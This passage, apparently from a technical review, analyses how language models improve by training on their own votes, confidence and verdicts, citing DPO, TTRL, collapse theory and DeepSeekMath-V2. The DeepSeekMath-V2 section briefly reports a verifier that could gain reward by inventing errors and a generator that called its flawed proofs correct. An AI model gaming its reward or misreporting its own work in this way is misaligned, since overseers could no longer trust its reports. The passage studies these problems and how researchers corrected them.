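Pairs let the model learn from rejected answers too. The usual method for pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. For an accepted answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same question, DPO minimises

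$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a setting that controls how strongly the model responds to each preference. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the accepted answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. The loss flattens as the accepted answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have little influence.

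With either method, Song and colleagues' bound guarantees that one round raises accuracy by at least the gap minus the update error. If filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, as in the first example, and training reproduces the filtered answers to within two points, one sample from the new model is right at least 58% of the time. Running the filter again then adds less, because training has already built the gain from the model's judgment into its answers.

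How much less depends on whether the judge's mistakes change from one reading to the next. With the judge from that example and perfect training, every round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.25 if the judge decides independently each time. If it always gives the same answer the same verdict, the first round removes everything it would reject, leaving nothing for the second round to remove.

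| | Fresh verdicts: accuracy | Remaining gap | Repeated verdicts: accuracy | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40% | 20 points | 40% | 20 points |
| After one round | 60% | 17 points | 60% | 0 |
| After two rounds | 77% | 11 points | 60% | 0 |
| After three rounds | 88% | 6 points | 60% | 0 |

Larger models should be closer to the right-hand columns, since they mostly repeat their first verdict.

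### Two or three rounds on GSM8K

Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each of which reasoned about an answer before giving a yes/no verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the 7B model filtered by choice probability instead, the gap was near zero after one round. The gap also levelled off on MATH.

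Part of the first round's improvement came from the models learning to put answers in the required format. The 7B and 14B models ended that round with higher accuracy than the filtered answers they had trained on. Before training, a grader that accepted answers only in the required format gave lower scores than one that also accepted them elsewhere in the text. After one round, the two graders agreed.

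For the 7B model, coverage rose over the rounds with few samples per question but fell with many. Song and colleagues suggest that the model could not recognise rare right answers, so training on its own selections made them rarer. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly 3% of the time, which gives a 95% chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct. If training cuts the 3% to 0.5%, that chance falls to 39%. Single-sample accuracy on the question drops by only 2.5 points, which gains on easier questions can easily offset in the average.

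Later rounds can also gain less for reasons other than a faulty judge. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), an external checker verified the answers, but coverage with eight samples still rose more slowly over time. The second round's gain was about a quarter of the first's on easier problems and about half on harder ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran two established self-training methods for five rounds on medical questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose and then fell under both, possibly because the model overfitted to questions it could already answer. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) found that difficulty also matters, with accuracy declining over the rounds on very easy tasks and becoming unstable on very hard ones.

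### Self-Verified Distillation

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) put much more computation into the filter. They took about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions from a public collection and discarded the supplied answers. Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model that was already post-trained, wrote eight solutions to each question and put them through three checks.

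In the cycle-consistency check, the model guesses the question from the solution alone, then decides whether its guess matches the real question. In the factual check, it looks for false statements, arithmetic mistakes and faulty logic. In the correctness check, it produces its own reference solution and accepts only a complete answer. Each check is run five times, and a solution must pass all 15 runs. The developer trains on the first solution to pass for each question.

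Requiring unanimous verdicts can make a weak judge strict. If right solutions pass each verdict 95% of the time and wrong ones 70%, and the verdicts are independent, 46% of right solutions pass all 15 but only 0.5% of wrong ones do. Repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent, so the real filter must be much weaker. The filter also needs enough candidates. With one solution per question, moving from three repetitions of each check to five cut the average gain in mathematics from 3.6 points to 1.5, probably because too few solutions survived.

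The table shows the accuracy of a single answer on test sets that were not used for training or for choosing checkpoints. The middle column shows a control model trained on its own solutions without self-verification.

| Test set | Before training | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
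| GPQA Diamond | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

The average gains are 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in code. (The abstract's figures of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 are sums over the two test sets in each subject.) Training without the filter produced more than half of the science gain. In code, unfiltered training lowered scores, so the gain depended on the filter.

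The control matters because self-training can teach a model to finish its answers properly. Lee and Liang discarded solutions with incomplete reasoning or no final answer before any judging. The smallest model they trained, with 0.6 billion parameters, went from 16.7% to 26.4% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A model that scores below chance is probably failing to give readable answers, so much of the gain may come from fixing this.

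For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, the filter beats the control by 6 points on the test sets, but this figure probably overstates its advantage. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of pool size and strictness. The combination with the largest pool and the strictest filter gained 10 points on AIME 2026, while the other eight gained between 1.0 and 4.7. On the four mathematics sets they used to choose checkpoints, that same combination gained an average of 5.0 points, compared with 3.8 for unfiltered training.

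The filter also changes the mix of questions the model trains on, because it drops any question with no passing solution. The control therefore cannot separate the benefit of better solutions from that of a different mix of questions. The design of the checks did matter, however, since with the same pool size and number of repetitions, simply asking whether the answer was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics instead of 8.4.

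Lee and Liang also ran the three checks at answering time on the untrained model, which took up to 168 calls per problem. With the checks, untrained Qwen3-4B scored 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT, while the trained model scored 69.3% and 46.0% with one call. Training did better in five of six comparisons across three model sizes and both test sets. This is close to what absorption predicts, since one sample after training did about as well as selection had before it. Running the checks on the trained model's answers would show whether any of the judging advantage remained.

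### Knights and Knaves

Researchers need correct labels on the training questions to measure how much better training would have gone with a perfect judge. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured this with Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out which each person is. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

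Qi and colleagues trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each one 16 times. In the basic setting, an answer counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were approvals and as bad if at least 60% were rejections. They discarded the rest and paired good and bad answers to the same puzzle for DPO. For comparison, they also made pairs using the correct solutions.

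| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round with correct labels | 46.6% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with correct labels | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with correct labels, the second on larger puzzles | 53.3% |

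One round of fine-tuning with self-verdicts gave 62% of the gain from one round with correct labels. In a second round, starting from the same model at 40.7%, self-verdicts added 2.6 points and correct labels added 12.5. The model could still learn a lot from these puzzles, but its own labels limited its improvement.

Even the small later gains are uncertain, because Qi and colleagues tried four approval thresholds in each later round and the table shows the best result. In the third round, the other three thresholds all gave accuracy below the 43.3% the model had already reached.

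Using puzzles with four or five people in the second round raised accuracy to 44.8%, about the same as repeating the smaller puzzles twice. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained much less from its own verdicts, rising from 17.3% to 19.4%, whereas correct labels raised it to 30.6%.

Gemma 3 12B came closest to matching its label-trained counterpart, rising from 47.5% before training to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for the counterpart. This result used a different method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer for up to four rounds. Each training pair consists of an answer the model rejected and the revision it then accepted. With plain verdicts, the 12B model reached 51.1%.

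The 12B model trained with correct labels reached 53.6% after only one round and no revisions. A second round might have raised its accuracy, as it did for the 4B model. Revision also needs a capable model. In a sample of 100 answers by the 4B model, one revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. For the 1B model, revision corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, and training on revisions left its accuracy at 7.8%.

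The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. After Gemma 3 4B was trained on its judgments of 20,000 general reasoning samples, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

### Equations for the levelling off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowing with a pair of differential equations. U_s, the solver's uncertainty, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to one sampled answer. U_v, the verifier's uncertainty, is the same quantity for an answer chosen from a pool with the model's help. The gap between them is G = U_s − U_v. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap drives both quantities down over training time t:

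$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b)$$

The constants α and β are the speeds at which the two uncertainties respond, with α larger than β, while k and b describe how the driving force depends on the gap. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for G alone, whose solution is an exponential decay:

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \frac{b}{k}$$

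The gap shrinks quickly at first and then settles at b/k, which need not be zero. By the end, the solver's uncertainty has fallen by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

If α is twice β, the solver's total gain is twice the part of the starting gap that can close. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start because the verifier improves too. A developer could in principle fit the curve to the first few passes through the data and predict where training will level off.

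Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on MATH and GSM8K. The curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K.

A close fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential with adjustable constants can follow almost any curve that falls and levels off. A bigger problem is that the verifier drops answers with low self-scores and then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token. This would tend to produce a gap in uncertainty even if the self-scores were random. The equations may therefore describe a model growing more confident in answers it already favoured, whether or not its self-scores are useful.

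Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The replacements raised Llama-3.2-3B's final MATH accuracy from 49.2% to about 52.5%, but did not help it on GSM8K. Whether they came early, late or throughout made little difference.

### Training on agreement

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on both its answers and its verdicts on those answers, using only cases in which the two agreed. They had noticed that ChatGPT could answer 15 to "what is 7+8" and then reply "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

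A model could agree with itself perfectly by approving every answer. To prevent this, Li and colleagues asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer about half the time on some tasks, so that it had to answer "False" in those cases to be consistent. On other tasks, the model chose between two options presented in random order.

Alpaca-30B, an early open model, was trained on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia and rewriting text in a given style. The table shows averages across the tasks. The scores for answers combine exact grading with ratings by GPT-4, so they give only a rough picture.

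| | Agreement | Answer score | Verdict accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| Trained on all cases | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| One round on cases that agree | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Two rounds | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Three rounds | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Training on unfiltered cases changed little, so the first round's gains came from the filter. After that round, agreement kept rising but the answers got no better. This was clearest in a task where the model had to change exactly one number in a sum to reach a target. Between the first and third rounds, agreement rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, while the accuracy of the answers fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. One possible reason is that the validator's prompt covered only whether the new sum was correct, so an answer could pass even if it broke the rule about changing one number.

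On trivia, answer accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.1% in the first round, slightly below the 68.4% from unfiltered training. The same limit appeared with single-round filtering.

### What a closed gap can mean

A gap may close during training for at least three reasons. The model may have learned from its own judgments and stopped writing answers it would reject. Its answers may have become so similar that choosing among them makes little difference. Or it may have become worse at judging, for example by learning to approve whatever it now writes.

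These can happen together, and even complete absorption leaves errors that the judge shares with the author. In the earlier example with repeated verdicts, 40% of the answers are still wrong after training, and the judge accepts every one of them. The judge has not got worse, but training has left only the wrong answers it cannot detect.

A smaller gap therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has improved. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models using an answer that the last model in a sequence wrote after reading the others' attempts. The paper reports that the average gap shrank by 26–40% and accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the method helped.

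To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could keep the old model and a labelled set of its answers, then swap authors and judges:

| Test after training | Verdicts absorbed | Answers became alike | Judge got worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model judges new answers | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Gap remains |
| New model judges old answers | Gap about as large as before | Gap about as large as before | Smaller gap |
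| Correct labels select among new answers | Gain depends on remaining coverage | Little gain | Gain depends on remaining coverage |

If the model has learned to produce the answers it would have selected, its single-sample accuracy, as scored by a grader that ignores format, should also rise by about the size of the old gap.

Qi and colleagues come closest to running these tests. Over three rounds on the puzzles, Gemma 3 4B's coverage with 32 samples stayed between 77% and 79%, and training on correct labels still produced large gains, so the pools still contained right answers. The model also became a much better judge after one round of training. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones before training, and 31 and 9 afterwards. Yet the next round with its own labels added only 2.6 points. The most likely explanation is that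 the model could not recognise many of its remaining errors, although the sample is small and covers only the first round.

Song and colleagues' results fit a loss of variety better, since coverage with many samples fell, but coverage is an imperfect measure of variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared fine-tuning on accepted answers with a form of reinforcement learning on GSM8K. By direct measures, fine-tuning increased variety and reinforcement learning reduced it, yet coverage with 8 or 32 samples did not clearly differ between them. Researchers should therefore also count the distinct answers and methods in each pool.

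Other experiments show that training a model to judge answers can improve the answers it writes, at least when the labels are correct. In work on learning to self-verify, Chen and colleagues rewarded models only for judging their own solutions correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B then averaged 21.7% on six mathematics sets, compared with 20.2% after training only to solve problems. The 7B model averaged 38.4% after training as a judge and 38.9% after training to solve problems, but it wrote about a quarter as many tokens when trained as a judge. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a model to revise its answers using a verifier's feedback and rewarded it for a correct final answer. The model's first attempts, made before any feedback, became about 30% more accurate in relative terms.

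Neither result shows that the models learned to check their work while writing. A model that judges a solution by solving the problem again gets practice at solving it, whether the reward is for judging or for solving. Shorter solutions with the same accuracy could result from better checking, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret them. Training a judge only on problems it cannot solve, but whose solutions it can check, would be a clearer test.

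## Reinforcement learning on the model's own votes, confidence and verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, software gives each answer a reward, and a small change to the model's parameters makes the rewarded answers more likely. The updated model then writes new answers, so the training data doesn't become outdated as it can during a round of fine-tuning. For mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a reference answer or a set of tests. Label-free methods instead base the reward on agreement among the model's answers, its confidence in what it wrote, or its explicit verdict on an answer. Only the verdict requires the model to read an answer and assess it.

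### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer serves as the label. An answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. The update uses 32 of the answers and compares each reward r with the average for the same question:

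$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 4 of 10 answers match the label, those 4 each get an A of +1.22 and the other 6 each get −0.82. The update makes answers with a positive A more likely and the rest less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The table shows the single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each test set.

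| Test set | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Some of the gain in mathematics probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote its longest answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems. They averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and only 26% were right. After training, its answers to the same problems averaged 624 tokens and 71% were right.

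On AIME, the vote gave the 7B model the right label for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose all ten answers to a question are wrong, and the most common, 15, appears twice. The vote wrongly rewards those two answers but correctly gives the other eight a zero.

But the 92% makes the training signal look better than it is. Eight of the ten rewards based on the vote are correct, yet the update still makes the wrong answer, 15, more likely. The true label would give all ten answers a reward of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

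### How repeated votes entrench the first majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this kind of training leads on a single question. They assume that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is a weight b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best new distribution f′ multiplies the old probability of each response y by a factor that depends on its reward:

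$$f'(y) = \frac{f(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a vote, r is 1 for responses that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so the factor is e^(1/b) for the first group and 1 for the second. If the majority answer has total probability q, its new probability is

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{1/b}}{q\,e^{1/b} + 1 - q}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/b), much as a good judge's acceptance multiplies the odds of a right answer. But the update favors the majority answer even when it is wrong.

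The table follows one question with b = 1, which gives a factor of 2.72. The majority answer starts at 40% and another answer at 30%.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

This sharpening raises single-sample accuracy on this question from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, and lowers it from 30% to 3% if the other answer is right. Real training takes smaller steps, so the change is slower, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if every step raises it and the majority answer never changes.

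With a finite number of samples, the majority answer can change by chance. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes votes that are wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong from votes that miss the most probable answer because of sampling error. Drawing more samples removes only the sampling error.

If every question behaved this way in isolation, accuracy after training could not exceed that of a large majority vote before it, but the measured accuracy does. He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while a single answer after vote training was right 68.1% of the time. They label these results AIME 2024, but the trained model's score is the one Zuo and colleagues give for AMC. Training on some questions must therefore have changed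 the model's answers to others.

### Rewarding confidence

Confidence rewards don't need several answers to agree, or even a final answer that software can extract. The simplest one is the log-probability that the model gives to its own response. Putting r = log f(y) into the formula for the best update gives

$$f'(y) \propto f(y)^{1 + 1/b}$$

With b = 1, the update squares every probability and rescales the results. This favours the most probable whole response rather than the most common final answer, so it can move the model in the opposite direction from training on votes. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, one 40% line of reasoning led to 15 and three 20% lines led to the right answer, 12. Vote training would reward 12. One full update on log-probability would cut the probability of 12 from 60% to 43%, because the most probable single response leads to 15.

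Huang, Block and colleagues formalised sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). They describe self-improvement as moving a model toward responses to which it already assigns high probability, and analyse this without repeated rounds.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds, again with log-probability as the reward. They measure how unsure the model is at the start by

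$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\max_y f_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the most likely response to every prompt has a probability of 1 in 1,000, κ₀ is 1,000. A round of training fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. Fu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the failure rate after one round on n samples is at least of the order of

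$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. A very unsure model therefore needs many samples. With repeated rounds, the influence of κ₀ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/√n.

These are guarantees that the model will become sure of its answers. The "optimal" response in the failure condition is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that settles on a wrong answer to every question can satisfy it. The title refers to self-rewarding language models, which developers usually train on the models' own written verdicts, but a log-probability is computed in generating a response and involves no assessment of it.

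### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either correct labels or a vote among eight answers. At first, training on votes matched or beat training on labels on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. As training on votes continued, the share of answers that agreed with the vote kept rising, while accuracy on the test problems fell.

They then tested the vote reward and four confidence rewards while varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually lost accuracy, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Using more answers per question made the votes more reliable but caused the collapse to happen sooner. Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer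 stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

The confidence rewards failed in different ways. A response's total probability falls with every added token, so rewarding high total probability led to very short answers. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewards based on votes or on self-certainty, which compares the model's token probabilities with a uniform distribution, degraded more slowly.

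To see what happens on individual problems, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH problems one at a time, with a reward based on the average log-probability of the response's tokens. On 22 of them, the model just became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two others and from right to wrong on one. This fits the sharpening argument, but the experiment rewarded confidence, so it doesn't directly test rewards based on votes.

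Whether vote training collapsed depended heavily on the number of training problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, and those with 512 or more collapsed. The pattern held for three random seeds at 32, 128 and 512 problems. Repetition can't have caused the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the stable 32-problem runs, but saw most problems only once or twice in the largest set, of 16,384, where training collapsed. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, which may be one reason Zuo and colleagues' training worked there.

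He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that its initial majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. After 100 steps, none of the majority-vote labels were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. So improvement on other problems is poor evidence that the model's votes were correct, let alone that it can judge answers.

### Why wrong labels sometimes cancel

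In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain how training on wrong labels can help. All questions share the model's parameters, and each update combines many questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label on one question therefore matters little unless the errors on many questions push the parameters in the same direction.

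They calculated the update from vote labels and the update from correct labels on the same responses, for five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. They also deliberately corrupted correct labels. Flipping each label independently with probability ε shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its size but doesn't change its direction. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates was about 1, so the direction was the same. When they flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

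This helps explain how a model trained on its own votes can be more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Still, training on correct labels improved the vote more. Over all of MATH-500, vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points and label training raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with label training. Vote training mostly taught the model to give in one attempt an answer that it would previously have reached by voting.

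These runs lasted only 20 steps, and Wilson and colleagues trained only one model. They point out that Qwen models can also improve from rewards unrelated to correctness. The errors also had a small component shared across steps, and they accumulated slightly faster than independent random errors would.

### Why more problems can cause collapse

A shared push on the parameters could explain why collapse depends on the number of problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models N questions that each have two possible answers, + and −. Half the questions initially favour + and half favour −. The model's preference on question i is

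$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where a positive z favours +. The parameter u_i belongs to that question alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could stand for a general tendency to give a particular number as the answer. With step size η and votes among three samples, the average change over time is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

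Here p is the probability of + on the question, and F̄ is the average of F over all questions. The first term pushes p on each question toward the answer that is already more probable. It shrinks as N grows, because each question comes up less often in training. The second term pushes p in the same direction on every question, and it doesn't shrink as N grows, because every question contributes to v.

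F̄ is zero while the questions are evenly balanced between + and −. Suppose the model gives every question's preferred answer a probability of 62%, and chance then moves all the questions slightly toward +. The preferred answer's probability rises to 65% on questions that favour + and drops to 60% on those that favour −. F is now 0.067 for the first group and −0.047 for the second, so F̄ is positive and pushes every question further toward +. The imbalance grows while the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79% and shrinks above that.

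The outcome is therefore a race. If the questions sharpen quickly, they become too confident for the imbalance to grow. With more questions, each one sharpens more slowly, and the imbalance has longer to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left(F^*/F(a)\right)}$$

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the initial strength of each preference and F* is the largest value of F. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and preferred answers at 62%, the threshold was 536 questions. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, every question converged on the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. The closeness of 536 to He and colleagues' threshold means little, since halving the coupling would raise it more than fourfold.

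Ding also ran vote training 924 times on small Transformer networks that had to determine whether three digits had a larger sum than three others. One version of the network had almost no shared direction, because swapping the two groups of digits always reversed its preference, and it collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a shared parameter with a strong effect, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. An ordinary network with one set of starting weights collapsed in none of six runs on 16 problems and in all six on 512 or more.

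These interventions are good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. The theory was less successful at using measurements taken before training to predict which networks would collapse. Its predictions were correct in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. Rewarding the networks for keeping the two answers balanced stopped them from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because they settled on another arbitrary rule. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

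Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Peek at the Answer* that language models trained on their own votes eventually gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches. Their method blocks updates through the tokens of the final answer, so training can change only the reasoning and formatting. This removes one way a model can learn to give the same answer everywhere, and training stayed stable.

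On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.0% with this method and 75.1% with correct labels, compared with 71.0% for the best checkpoint of ordinary vote training. The method also rewards less common answers in proportion to their frequency and has the model compare pairs of solutions, so the gain over ordinary vote training isn't due to the blocking alone.

### Rewarding an explicit verdict

He et al. tested self-verdicts on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from Korman's experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, with a prompt that asked whether a proposed expression used the right numbers and reached the target. Both models ended with higher accuracy than when they were trained with a log-probability reward. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

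The paper is not entirely clear about where the reward came from. It states that the reward computation used a program with access to the ground truth. But it also calls the self-verdict the "proxy reward used during training", compares the method with a separate run on correct rewards, and reports that results depended on the wording of the judging prompt. None of this would make sense if the program had supplied the reward in both runs, so the program probably only measured how accurate the verdicts were.

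On that reading, the model learned from its own judgments without the collapse that votes and confidence produced. Countdown is a favourable case, though, because the model can check an expression with a few steps of arithmetic but has to search to find one. The base 1.7B model improved with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

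He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, and argue that such rewards stay reliable as the model improves. This is true of a compiler, but a model's verdicts can change whenever training changes the model, and its new answers may contain mistakes that are harder to catch.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used explicit verdicts on a much harder task, writing mathematical proofs. The researchers, at DeepSeek, first collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and give it the same score as the experts.

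A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof a low score while inventing the errors it listed. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second judge, the meta-verifier. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

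They then used the verifier to train a proof generator, starting from the verifier's own weights. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. To correct this, they had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both parts:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

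R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how closely the self-assigned score matches it, and R_meta is the quality of the written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets 0. A generator that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

As the generator improved, the verifier had to be trained on labels for harder proofs. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the errors it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these errors, and a 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human labels.

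The finished model wrote and judged its own proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as complete and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. For each problem it fully solved, it had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and for the others it usually identified real faults in its proofs.

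This is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge proofs it has written. But Shao and colleagues report no result for the same search without judging, so the evidence doesn't show how much the verdicts helped beyond the extra attempts. In a smaller test on shortlisted Olympiad problems, the proofs the model scored highest were better than its average proof, but the project's own verifier graded them.

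### Which failures count against self-judgment

A collapse under vote training is weak evidence about whether the model can judge answers, because the model never assessed one. On the AIME problem where Zhao and colleagues' self-judge picked out the only correct solution, vote training would have reinforced the most common wrong answer. When training on confidence rewards ends in very short or repetitive text, that is likewise weak evidence about the model's ability to judge. These failures do count against the claim that agreement or confidence can replace a correctness label over a long training run.

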